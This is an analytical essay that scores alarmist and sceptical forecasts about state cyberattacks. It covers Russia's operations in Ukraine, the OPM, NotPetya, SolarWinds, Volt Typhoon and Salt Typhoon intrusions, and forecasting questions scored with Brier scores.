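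Two later attacks did more harm. In October 2022 GRU hackers tripped the circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation and caused a power cut while missiles were hitting the grid. The security company Mandiant disclosed the attack only in November 2023, so the first assessments of cyber operations in the war could not include it. In December 2023 hackers wrecked much of the internal network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, many for days.

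Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine also became far more frequent. Microsoft counted 15 in December 2021 and 125 in March 2022, according to FPRI's *Russia's Use of Cyberattacks* (2022). Ukraine's computer emergency team reported more than 1,123 attacks in the first six months of the war, about three times the pre-war rate. Mandiant saw more destructive attacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years.

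Some warnings also covered the West. CSIS's *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine*, published before the invasion, said that Russian cyberattacks could extend to US critical infrastructure. Two days after the invasion, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether such an attack would succeed before 2023, and later resolved it as "No".

### Why more attacks did not mean more effect

The most detailed assessment of the military results is Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. Bateman concluded that disruptive cyber operations may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion but did negligible damage after that. Within several weeks they had dropped sharply in number, impact and novelty. He estimated that physical weapons did several orders of magnitude more damage to almost every type of target.

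Schulze and Kerttunen, writing for SWP, similarly found that Russian cyber operations had no major strategic effect on Ukraine's ability to resist, and noted that conventional bombing had shut down more than 40% of the country's power grid. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) observes that the expected "kill strike", which would have immediately plunged Ukraine into darkness, did not happen.

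Russia's many cyber attacks on Ukraine achieved little, partly because many of them were small. A count of attacks gives a wiper that erases one office's computers the same weight as it would give a program that blacked out a region. Victims also often recovered quickly. Some government networks were running again within hours of being wiped because copies of the data were stored elsewhere.

The hackers also used up their best opportunities. Getting into a well-chosen network can take months, and a wiper usually reveals the intruder, so each way in tends to work only once. Google's analysts concluded that the early attacks had wasted access gained months in advance. The hackers then turned to methods that needed less planning, such as simpler wipers and floods of traffic. These kept the number of attacks high, but each attack did less damage.

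Finally, Russian hackers mostly attacked the same kinds of target that Russian missiles hit, such as communications, electricity and transport, and a cyberattack adds little if a missile is about to hit the same place.

Bateman thinks that gathering intelligence was probably the hackers' main job during the war, but he found little sign that it helped Russia. Russian artillery, for example, seems to have found its targets mainly with drones. He partly blames Russia's commanders, who did not plan the war to make good use of intelligence. The hackers may therefore have stolen plenty of information that the army failed to use.

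### Explanations specific to Russia

The evidence mostly contradicts one popular explanation, that nobody told the hackers about the invasion in time. The Kremlin kept its plans so secret that many ground troops did not know they were going to war, and SWP suspects that cyber units were just as poorly prepared. But Giles (2023) argues in the Chatham House paper *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* that the cyber forces were better prepared than the tanks and infantry. He cites the surge of destructive attacks in January and February and the long preparation behind the Viasat attack. Hackers can prepare for months without knowing the date of an invasion, but the Viasat attack came an hour before the troops moved, so somebody must have told at least that team.

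Giles instead favors the explanation that Russia expected to win within days and so wanted Ukraine's networks intact. A puppet government in Kyiv would have needed them, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Complex Reality of Cyber War and Ukraine*. The timing of the grid attack is consistent with this explanation, because the hackers planted their program in February but did not try to use it until April, after the advance on Kyiv had failed. Russia also had missiles in February but did not begin its mass strikes on the grid until October. These delays suggest that the early quiet was partly a choice, but that does not explain why the later attacks achieved so little.

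Ukraine's defences are the explanation with the strongest evidence, because they stopped specific attacks. Microsoft caught WhisperGate early, and defenders disarmed Industroyer2. Ukraine had eight years of Russian hacking to learn from, and it moved government data to cloud storage abroad. The United States and Britain sent specialists in December 2021. Google gave a Ukrainian news site, and then 2,300 more sites, free protection against denial-of-service attacks. Lewis had said in February that hardening the country's networks would not be enough. After the invasion, in CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, he named Ukraine's better-than-expected defences as the primary reason for Russia's limited success. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security and from a government that needed to keep up morale, so some caution is needed.

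Missiles were also easier to use. Two weeks into the war, Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues pointed out in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare* (2022) that shelling a substation is far easier than hacking it from Moscow. Alperovitch had said the same before the invasion, which counts in this explanation's favour because most of the others came afterwards. The damage to the grid also supports it. Bombing shut down a large part of the grid, while the only wartime power cut in 2022 publicly traced to hackers came from one substation.

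Gavin Wilde, also of the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed three decades of Russian military writing in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), looking for the cause in how Russia thinks about and organises its hackers. Russian officers rarely speak of "cyber" and instead use the term "information confrontation", a permanent struggle that covers propaganda as much as code, with no sharp distinction between peace and war. The army's Information Operations Troops, roughly a counterpart to US Cyber Command, were only about six to eight years old in 2022 and seemed designed mainly to counter hostile propaganda. Russia's best hackers worked for intelligence agencies that specialised in spying and subversion, and had little practice in fighting alongside ground forces.

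Wilde's account is plausible, but he calls its parts hypotheses, and some of what he knows about these troops comes from unverified leaks. Doctrine can also be used to argue for opposite outcomes, since Lewis used it before the war to predict a devastating first strike and Wilde used it afterwards to explain why there wasn't one.

These explanations can all be partly true. Bateman gives most weight to Russia's limited number of capable hackers, weaknesses in its other institutions, and Ukraine's defence. He doubts that cyber operations would have been much more useful to the army even if several of the causes had been different.

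### Was the verdict too harsh?

Several officials and companies think outside analysts have underrated the Russian effort. David Cattler and Daniel Black, who were then NATO intelligence officials, argued in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. In a version carried by Al Majalla, they object that pre-war forecasts set an unrealistic test by expecting cyber operations to win a war alone, which nobody expects of air power. In *The head of GCHQ says Vladimir Putin is losing the information war*, Jeremy Fleming called it "a fallacy" that cyber had not been a factor. He ran Britain's signals intelligence agency, so he had seen more than the public had. Microsoft described the Russian operations as large and skilful, though it too reported only limited effects on their targets.

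Kerr thinks both camps have a point, because network defenders see how many attacks arrive and how hard they are to stop, while outside analysts look at whether those attacks changed the course of the war. Bateman noticed that some supposed opponents hardly disagree. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and an early sceptic, said cyber might influence the war at the margins but would not decide it. Cattler and Black wrote that no single domain decides a war.

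The objection does show that Russia tried often. Ukraine, which was well prepared and had wealthy allies, prevented or quickly repaired much of the damage. A less prepared victim might have fared worse. The forecast was still wrong, because infrastructure did not go down across the country as Lewis had predicted.

### Later wars

The war in Ukraine is only one case, and some of its features may not recur. Ariel Levite lists three in another Carnegie Endowment paper: Russia's peculiar approach to cyber warfare, the amount of foreign help Ukraine received, and the experience of Ukraine's defenders.

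The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 lacked all three. A group called Predatory Sparrow, which many researchers link to Israel, disrupted Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by the exchange Nobitex. These attacks did harm, but aircraft and missiles did nearly all the damage that affected the outcome. This fits the pattern in Ukraine and suggests that Russian incompetence does not fully explain it.

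The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 may be different. President Trump said that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas, but he didn't say exactly how. If hackers did it, the raid would fit Bateman's view that the most capable militaries get their best results from cyber operations when the action is short and tightly limited. He leaves open how effective China's cyber operations would be against Taiwan, since China's cyber forces are probably larger than Russia's but have carried out far fewer disruptive attacks.

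### The score

| Forecast | Type | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Courtney and Wilson, December 2021: massive cyber and electronic attack | Alarmist | *Undecidable* |
| Healey, 12 January: cyberattack as the opening salvo | Alarmist | *True* |
| Alperovitch, January: no significant cyberattack on the grid | Deflationary | *True* |
| Uren, 27 January: Russia's advantage will not come from destructive hacking | Deflationary | *True* |
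| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, 8 February: cyber of secondary importance | Deflationary | *True* |
| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, 8 February: accidental spread the main cyber threat | Alarmist | *False* |
| Lewis, 18 February: all critical infrastructure disrupted | Alarmist | *False* |

All three deflationary forecasts were correct, but only one of the four alarmist forecasts was. Courtney and Wilson's forecast is *undecidable* because they never said how much would count as "massive". The disruption to wind turbines in Germany was an accident of the kind Maschmeyer and Kostyuk feared, but nothing in 2022 spread as NotPetya had, and deliberate attacks were the bigger problem throughout the year.

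The gap is less impressive than it looks. The three correct deflationary forecasts are nearly the same prediction about the same war, so they are closer to one success than to three. Alperovitch also got his mark partly because defenders disarmed Industroyer2, as the table counts harm rather than attempts. Healey was right that hackers would strike first. The alarmists' main error was to overestimate how much damage the attacks would do.

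All of these forecasts were about hacking in support of an invasion, where an attack has to work at a particular moment and compete with missiles. Hackers stealing a company's secrets in peacetime can wait for years and try again after each failure, and missiles can't replace them. The sceptics never claimed that hackers were bad at theft, and Kostyuk and Gartzke, who explained why Russia's cyberattacks added so little to its invasion, list stealing technology among the things cyber operations do best.

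## Which state intrusions were underestimated, and by whom?

People who argue that sceptics have underrated hacking most often cite five state operations: the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), NotPetya, SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Each was larger, longer or more threatening than defenders had thought. But the best-known sceptics had mostly predicted no catastrophe, and several expected heavy spying, so most of these operations do not contradict what they wrote.

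It therefore matters who made the mistake, because only a sceptic's failed forecast counts against the deflationary side. In some cases a sceptic did make a forecast that failed. In others, an agency or company wrongly believed its own network was safe, or nobody had forecast the harm at all. A scholar who thinks cyber war is unlikely has made no claim about whether a particular agency's network is secure, so the agency's failure to notice an intruder doesn't show that the scholar was wrong.

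### What the sceptics wrote

The most quoted sceptical text is Thomas Rid's 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". Rid, then at King's College London, argued that war must be violent and that no known cyberattack had been violent enough to qualify. He classed political hacking as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and expected all three to continue.

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, worried that whether hacking counts as war could become a purely academic question, since hacking might replace war without meeting the definition of it. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), he argued that predictions of cyber war inferred what attackers would do from what they could do, without considering motive. Drivers waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of them, but people cross without fear because drivers have nothing to gain from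 killing them.

Gartzke saw little for attackers to gain from a blackout. Blackouts are usually temporary, so one helps an attacker only if troops exploit it before power returns. Threatening a blackout is no easier, because proving the threat is real shows the victim which weakness to repair. Gartzke concluded that there would be no cyber Pearl Harbor, "except possibly" if a foreign power decided it could take on the US military in a conventional war. He called espionage "by far the most compelling scenario" for how the internet might transform political conflict.

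Joseph Nye of Harvard changed his emphasis over time. In a 2010 passage that Gartzke quotes, he described the new vulnerabilities that complex computer systems create for large states. By 2018, in *Is Cyber the Perfect Weapon?*, published by Project Syndicate, he thought cyber weapons had so far been oversold and were more useful for signalling or sowing confusion than for physical destruction. He still thought the danger was real, and wrote that potential adversaries were already known to have put malicious software in the American electricity grid.

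*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) counted 272 major cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Espionage accounted for 148 (54%), low-cost disruption such as knocking websites offline for 89 (33%), and attempts to degrade or destroy something for 35 (13%). Only 11 operations appeared to have won even a temporary political concession. Valeriano and Jensen concluded that states had shown restraint and that hacking rarely decided anything. They also warned that a more aggressive American policy could provoke escalation, which makes them alarmists on that point, though they gave no date. Their data cover only the operations that came to light, and they wrote that there were surely countless others.

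Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, asked for evidence more than they made forecasts. They accepted that the risks from criminals and hostile states were "real and pressing", and that espionage and floods of junk traffic were well documented. They objected to doomsday claims that the public could not check. One came from *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, which said China had planted "logic bombs" (hidden programs that can be triggered later to do damage) in American infrastructure. Brito and Watkins called this speculation because it rested on anonymous sources.

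Brito and Watkins had grounds for suspicion, because Clarke and Knake had also linked hackers or malicious software to blackouts in North America in 2003 and Brazil in 2007. Official investigators ruled out malicious software in the North American case and blamed dirty insulators for the one in Brazil. Brito and Watkins also doubted that governments needed to step in to prevent the theft of company secrets, because the company itself suffers the loss and so has the best incentive to protect them. They called this an empirical question and put the burden of proof on those who wanted regulation.

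Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, made the boldest claims about China. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (Lindsay 2015), he thought the United States was unlikely to suffer either a digital Pearl Harbor or "death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage". He saw strong evidence of aggressive Chinese spying but doubted that China could make good use of what it stole. He was more dismissive of the threat of sabotage. Attacking physical infrastructure takes careful testing, planning and intelligence, and he found "little evidence of skill or subtlety" in the Chinese military's cyber operations.

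Some readers immediately disagreed with Lindsay, who had said only that China's ability to attack the grid "cannot be discounted". Brenner (2015), a former inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), pointed out that the Pentagon was spending huge sums on its own power supplies because it could not rely on the civilian grid in a crisis. The Diplomat's *Are We Exaggerating China's Cyber Threat?* (2015) compared Lindsay's view with a Chinese military textbook, which suggested that the armed forces would deal with targets such as electrical grids.

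### The OPM records

On 7 May 2014 hackers entered the network of the US Office of Personnel Management with a login stolen from a contractor. By the time the agency discovered them on 15 April 2015, they had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, with some overlap. The background-check files covered applicants' debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts.

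OPM had found a different intruder in March 2014. Its staff watched that one for two months and removed it on 27 May, not knowing that the second had arrived 20 days earlier. In July the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, said in a television interview that no information had been lost, but the second intruder was copying the background files that summer.

OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious security weaknesses since 2007. In November 2014 his office suggested that OPM consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but OPM kept them running. OPM was overconfident, first about whether a theft was happening and then about its scale. In June 2015 it announced a theft affecting about 4 million people, and a month later it raised the total to about 22 million.

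Lindsay's brief had come out weeks earlier. The theft supports his main prediction, that Chinese espionage would increase. He had also written that Chinese hackers were especially aggressive towards firms and campaign groups less able to defend themselves than government bodies. This implies that government bodies are better defended, which does not fit OPM very well.

### NotPetya

Russian military hackers took control of the update system for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. By 14 April 2017 they had sent out an update containing a backdoor. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, which victims noticed almost immediately because it made their computers unusable.

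NotPetya spread by itself to more than 60 countries and did roughly $10 billion of damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

Security specialists were not surprised to see another fast-spreading program. The month before, WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that NotPetya also used. Microsoft had released a fix in March. Serhii Demediuk, then head of Ukraine's cyber police, said antivirus companies had repeatedly told M.E.Doc's makers that their security was poor. But no prominent forecaster is known to have predicted that an attack on Ukrainian businesses would do billions of dollars of damage elsewhere. Because the error was about scale, NotPetya belongs mostly with the harms that nobody forecast.

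Gartzke's prediction held up slightly less well than the others here, though it was at most half wrong. He wrote that most damage from cyberattacks would be repaired quickly and with a "comparatively modest" investment. Maersk did rebuild its network in about ten days, but it put its losses at up to $300 million. But Gartzke had also allowed that the disruption itself could be "tremendously costly", citing power grids, airports and communications as examples.

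### SolarWinds

Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the software company SolarWinds by September 2019. In March 2020 the company unknowingly began sending customers updates that contained the hackers' code. The security company FireEye found the code in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers had used the updates and other methods to get further into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

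The government had two defences that might have caught them. One was Einstein, a system that checked federal agencies' internet traffic for the patterns of known attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in January 2016 that Einstein did not look for unusual behaviour, so a new kind of attack could get past it. The other was US Cyber Command's 2018 strategy, which aimed to learn adversaries' intentions and to "counter attacks close to their origins", as Valeriano and Jensen quote it.

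Neither worked. The Justice Department did notice odd traffic from the SolarWinds software in May 2020, but investigators could not find the cause. The mistake was again overconfidence, this time about how long an intruder could stay hidden and how far one compromised update could reach. It does not count against Valeriano and Jensen, because they had expected less of the American strategy than the government did, calling the belief that going on the offensive would stop foreign hackers a "dangerous myth".

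### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and several governments publicly identified the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had had access to victims' networks for at least five years, which puts its earliest known entry in early 2019 or before. The agencies have not published a full count of victims. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2023 that Chinese military hackers had entered about two dozen critical organisations in a year. Some victims were small, such as an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The hackers spent more than 300 days in its network, and the utility learned of them from the FBI.

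Many people had warned of something like this, including Clarke, Knake, Brenner and Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA. *China and the Power Grid* (Segal, 2014) reports that Rogers told a congressional panel in November 2014 that China and "one or two" other countries could shut down the grid or other critical infrastructure. But Rogers was talking about what China could do. People usually expected Chinese hackers to steal secrets, so the main errors were about intent and duration.

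Lindsay, a sceptic, misjudged China's hackers. He had not found skill and subtlety in its military hackers, but Volt Typhoon's intrusions required both. Its hackers mostly avoided malicious software and used the administrative tools already on their victims' computers, which made them look like ordinary staff. Lindsay had also read the constant friction in cyberspace as a sign that the states causing it "lack incentives to cause any real harm". But Chinese hackers have studied the controls of a foreign water system, which suggests that their government could see a use for real harm, at least in a war.

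In Lindsay's defence, he was describing the evidence available in 2015, and China reorganised its military cyber forces at the end of that year. His description may have been accurate when he wrote it, but it was a poor guide to the next ten years. Volt Typhoon has still not made an attack on infrastructure work, which he thought was the hardest part.

Brito and Watkins are harder to judge. Nobody has publicly shown that China planted logic bombs in the American grid, so their narrow complaint still holds. But a hacker with an administrator's password may not need a logic bomb to disrupt the grid. In March 2018 US agencies publicly accused Russian government hackers of entering energy networks, and the advisories on Volt Typhoon later gave the kind of technical detail that Brito and Watkins had asked for. It was fair of them to call the logic bomb story speculation in 2011, but it was closer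 to the truth than their article suggested.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another group that works for the Chinese state, broke into telephone and internet companies. The public first heard of the intrusions in the autumn of 2024, but US and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the activity went back to at least 2021. In December 2024 the White House counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. By the following August the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and had victims in 80 countries.

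The hackers collected call and message records for more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area, and targeted the phones of people in both 2024 presidential campaigns. They also got into systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

Computer scientists such as Susan Landau had warned for years that building wiretap access into phone networks would give spies a way in. This had already happened in Greece, where unknown intruders used a phone company's built-in tapping functions in 2004 and 2005 to eavesdrop on the prime minister and about a hundred others. American phone companies still set most of their own security standards, and officials largely trusted them to do so. The companies and officials misjudged how large the intrusions were and how long they lasted. None of the six sceptical texts had suggested that phone networks were safe from spies.

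### How long the intruders went unnoticed

| Operation | Earliest known entry | Discovery | Delay | What people got wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | May 2014 | April 2015 | 11 months | Occurrence, scale | False confidence |
| NotPetya | April 2017 | June 2017 | 10 weeks | Scale | Harm nobody forecast |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 months | Duration, scale | False confidence |
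| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or before | May 2023 | More than 4 years | Intent, duration | Failed forecast and false confidence |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or before | 2024 | About 3 years | Scale, duration | False confidence |

The dates for the two Typhoon groups describe the whole campaign as publicly known. Individual victims may have found the intruders sooner.

NotPetya has the shortest delay because its attackers wanted to destroy data. The other groups wanted to stay hidden, and did so for 11 months to more than four years. Someone scoring predictions one year after each entry would have known about only OPM and NotPetya. After two years, they would also have known about SolarWinds, but not about either Typhoon group.

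The true delays for espionage are probably longer than these figures, because the table includes only operations that someone has found and so omits the best-hidden ones. The five cases are also famous partly because they came as a surprise, so they cannot show how often sceptics or defenders are wrong.

Gartzke suggested that cyber spies may be easier to detect than human ones, because they leave traces in the computers they use. Gartzke may be right despite a four-year delay in detecting an intrusion, because human spies can last much longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. The delays in detecting cyber intrusions were still long enough to allow great harm.

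### Spying, sabotage and preparation

The sceptics' best reply is that most of these operations were espionage and none was a catastrophe. Lawson and Valeriano made this argument about SolarWinds in a Cato Institute article the week the news broke, after Senator Richard Durbin had called the hack "virtually a declaration of war".

They wrote before anyone knew the extent of the intrusion, but later investigations supported their view. The Russians had copied emails and files, and nobody has publicly shown that they destroyed anything. The reply also applies to the OPM breach. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that the United States would not have hesitated to take such personnel records from China, given the chance. Salt Typhoon also sought call records and access to politicians' phones, as one would expect of an intelligence service.

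Still, espionage can do lasting damage without coming anywhere near the catastrophe in Panetta's scenario. After the OPM theft, the CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could compare lists of diplomats with the stolen records and see who was missing. The stolen data also included fingerprints, which the victims cannot change.

The reply does not cover NotPetya, which was sabotage. The sceptics can fairly say, though, that NotPetya killed nobody, as far as is known, and did not paralyse any country outside Ukraine. The reply is weakest for Volt Typhoon. A small town's water utility holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, which supports the US agencies' judgement that the hackers were preparing for disruption. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan at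 a private meeting with Americans. China publicly denies involvement.

Volt Typhoon's intrusions differ from espionage, even if preparing for war is also normal for states. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed its own code in Russia's power grid, which may make Volt Typhoon less outrageous. But the theft of records has already done its damage by the time anyone discovers it, whereas pre-positioning does its damage later, if the hackers' government decides to use the access. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that the access is harmless.

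Gartzke's theory accounts for this better than the simple reply does. He argued that cyberattacks are useful only when armed force follows, and that the one possible exception to his forecast was a power ready to fight the United States. A China preparing to fight over Taiwan would fit that exception. His conclusion that cyberattacks are "at most a nuisance" for countries safe from invasion is harder to defend. China could benefit from disrupting American ports, power or communications without conquering the United States, if the disruption delayed American forces until China had taken Taiwan.

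Gartzke discussed a similar plan. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to weaken the US fleet long enough to seize territory and fortify it, and he imagined the same raid with bombs that disabled ships for only hours, days or weeks. He thought Japan would almost certainly not have started such a war. Neither the sceptics nor their critics have settled whether a delay of that length would be enough to help China take Taiwan.

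### How the sceptics' claims have held up

None of the six texts gave a deadline, so their claims get no credit under the scoring rule. But a single case can still refute a claim that something will not happen, and the table shows whether anything publicly known by December 2026 had done so.

| Sceptic | Would not happen, or was exaggerated | Would continue | Contradicted by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
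| Brito and Watkins, 2011 | Logic bombs in the US grid are speculation | Espionage, floods of junk traffic | Partly: states had access, but no bombs are publicly known |
| Rid, 2012 | Cyber war | Espionage, sabotage, subversion | No |
| Gartzke, 2013 | A cyber Pearl Harbor, unless the attacker is ready to fight the US | Espionage | No |
| Gartzke, 2013 | Damage that is slow or expensive to repair | Temporary disruption | Doubtful, because of NotPetya |
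| Lindsay, 2015 | A digital Pearl Harbor | Aggressive Chinese espionage | No |
| Lindsay, 2015 | Skilful or subtle Chinese military hacking | Spying and harassment | Yes, by Volt Typhoon |
| Nye, 2018 | Cyber weapons as a major means of physical destruction | Signalling, sowing confusion | No |
| Valeriano and Jensen, 2019 | Decisive results from hacking alone | Espionage, low-level disruption | No |

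Lindsay's doubt about industrial espionage is not in the table, because it depends on how well China can use what it steals.

The sceptics were most accurate when they predicted no catastrophe, which is the safest kind of forecast to make about a rare event. Their one clear failure was misjudging how capable one state's hackers were. Capability can change within a few years, and outsiders see little of it until someone catches the hackers at work.

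## How do the two records compare under one scoring rule?

Fifteen forecasts about cyberattacks had an event and a deadline clear enough to score. Twelve were alarmist and three were deflationary. Two of the fifteen are older predictions from Pew and Gartner, which both later made similar forecasts.

In the autumn of 2004, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,286 technology experts, officials and interested members of the public. According to its report, *The Future of the Internet I* (2005), 66% agreed that "at least one devastating attack" would hit the US power grid or information networks within ten years. Elon University, Pew's partner in the survey, reports that 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the prediction and 16% did not respond. Some of the doubters expected no attack serious enough to kill people or cause a very long outage. They were right, because no such attack had hit the country by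 the autumn of 2014.

Gartner (2010) predicted that online sabotage would disrupt and damage a G20 nation's critical infrastructure by 2015. ITPro's *G20 country due 'critical infrastructure attack' by 2015* interpreted this as the end of that year. The power cut in western Ukraine came just before that deadline but doesn't count, because Ukraine is not in the G20. Saudi Arabia is a member, and the Shamoon virus hit its state oil company in 2012. The mark is *undecidable* because that attack fits the forecast's literal wording, but the oil kept flowing, and Gartner's own example was a stock market that stayed shut for several weeks.

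For the seven forecasts about Ukraine, the invasion takes the place of a calendar deadline.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Side | Kind of operation | Deadline | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2002 | Major cyberterrorism event | Alarmist | Disruptive | End of 2003 | *False* |
| Pew Research Center | 2004 | Devastating attack on US networks or grid | Alarmist | Disruptive | Autumn 2014 | *False* |
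| Gartner | 2010 | G20 infrastructure disrupted and damaged | Alarmist | Disruptive | End of 2015 | *Undecidable* |
| Pew Research Center | 2014 | Widespread harm to a nation | Alarmist | Disruptive or theft | 2025 | *Undecidable* |
| Black Hat | 2017 | Successful attack on US infrastructure | Alarmist | Disruptive | Mid-2019 | *Late* |
| Black Hat | 2018 | Same | Alarmist | Disruptive | Mid-2020 | *Late* |
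| Gartner | 2021 | People harmed or killed | Alarmist | Disruptive | 2025 | *Undecidable* |
| Gartner | 2021 | Fatal attacks cost $50 billion | Alarmist | Disruptive | 2023 | *False* |
| Courtney and Wilson | 2021 | Massive cyber and electronic attack | Alarmist | Disruptive | Invasion | *Undecidable* |
| Healey | 2022 | Cyberattack as opening salvo | Alarmist | Disruptive | Invasion | *True* |
| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk | 2022 | Accidental spread the main cyber threat | Alarmist | Disruptive | Invasion | *False* |
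| Lewis | 2022 | All critical infrastructure disrupted | Alarmist | Disruptive | Invasion | *False* |
| Alperovitch | 2022 | No significant cyberattack on the grid | Deflationary | Disruptive | Invasion | *True* |
| Uren | 2022 | No advantage from destructive hacking | Deflationary | Disruptive | Invasion | *True* |
| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk | 2022 | Cyber of secondary importance | Deflationary | Disruptive | Invasion | *True* |

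### False alarms and misses

Of the twelve alarmist forecasts, one came true on time, two came true late, five were false and four are undecidable. If the late ones count as false alarms, the false alarm rate is 88% (seven of the eight forecasts with a clear result). All three deflationary forecasts were right.

The alarmists also failed to foresee most of the large operations that did happen. None of their dated forecasts describes SolarWinds, the two Typhoon campaigns or the theft of the OPM records. Pew's 2014 question might cover NotPetya if read loosely.

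| Kind of operation | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Undecidable | Reassurances | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive | 11 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Disruptive or theft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Espionage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-positioning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

These marks support the first half of the hypothesis that warnings of disruption did badly and warnings of espionage did well. Researchers who did not score forecasts have reached similar conclusions about disruption. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, writes in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that people long expected. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack on the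 grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

The second half is untested, because none of the fifteen forecasts is a dated warning of espionage. The closest is Uren's remark that hackers would help the Russian army more by gathering intelligence, and Bateman found little sign that they did.

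Warnings about espionage look much better if they don't have to give a date. Large thefts followed Susan Landau's warning about wiretap access, the inspector general's reports on OPM and the auditors' criticism of the Einstein system. But people remember these warnings because of the thefts. Auditors have probably written many similar reports about networks that no spy ever entered, and nobody has counted them.

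Reassurances have the same problem. In four of the five famous operations, the people responsible for a network were wrongly confident that it was safe, and all four were espionage or pre-positioning. If we counted their confidence as a deflationary forecast, the deflationary side would have four misses. But we would also have to count all the agencies and companies that were confident and right, and those cases don't make the news.

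A prediction with no deadline, whether it says that something will happen one day or that it never will, can be settled only if the event happens. That result always favours the alarmists, so including undated predictions would bias the count towards them. The count therefore leaves out both Lindsay's failed claim about unskilled Chinese hackers and Landau's successful warning.

### What Pew's 61% would score

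If the 61% who answered yes to Pew's question in 2014 were a probability, its Brier score would be:

- (0.61 − 0)² = 0.37 if the attack did not happen
- (0.61 − 1)² = 0.15 if it did

Compared with the 0.25 for always saying 50%, that is worse in the first case and better in the second.

But 61% is only the share of respondents who said yes, and it is consistent with very different average beliefs. Suppose everyone who said yes put the chance at 51%, and everyone who said no put it at 1%. The average belief would then be 0.61 × 51% + 0.39 × 1%, or about 32%. If the first group instead put it at 99% and the second at 49%, the average would be about 80%. Pew would have reported 61% in both cases, but if the attack did not happen, the first average would score 0.10 and the second 0.63.

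The same goes for the 66% in 2004 and for Black Hat's 60% and 69%. In each case, most respondents expected a serious attack, but the percentages don't show how surprised they should have been when it didn't come.

### Forecasts that gave a probability

On forecasting sites, participants give the probability itself. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which closed in 2026, collected probabilities from several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public, and its records show that it ranked the participants by a version of the Brier score. Survey respondents face no penalty for a careless "yes", but on a site like this it lowers the forecaster's rank.

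In December 2025 the programme opened the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. But there had to be credible reports that the hackers had used AI substantially and were linked to a state, and pure espionage did not count. The question resolved "No".

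A snapshot in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the crowd's estimate at 15% in mid-February, down from about 20% on 12 January. The final estimate was 4%. The 20%, 15% and 4% estimates score 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0016 respectively.

The passage of time alone explains most of the early fall. If a 20% chance is spread evenly over the 170 days from 12 January to 1 July, about 16% is left by mid-February if nothing has happened. Judging a crowd by its final forecast therefore makes it look more accurate than it was earlier, when the question was still open.

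The only dated forecast here purely about theft comes from Metaculus' *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to* (2023), a question about AI cyberattacks before 2025. In October 2024 the median forecast was 5%, though a few high forecasts pulled the average up to 10.1%. The final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved as "No". The October median of 5% therefore scores 0.0025. The thief did not have to be a state, but the theft had to be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, so an undiscovered theft would also have produced a "No".

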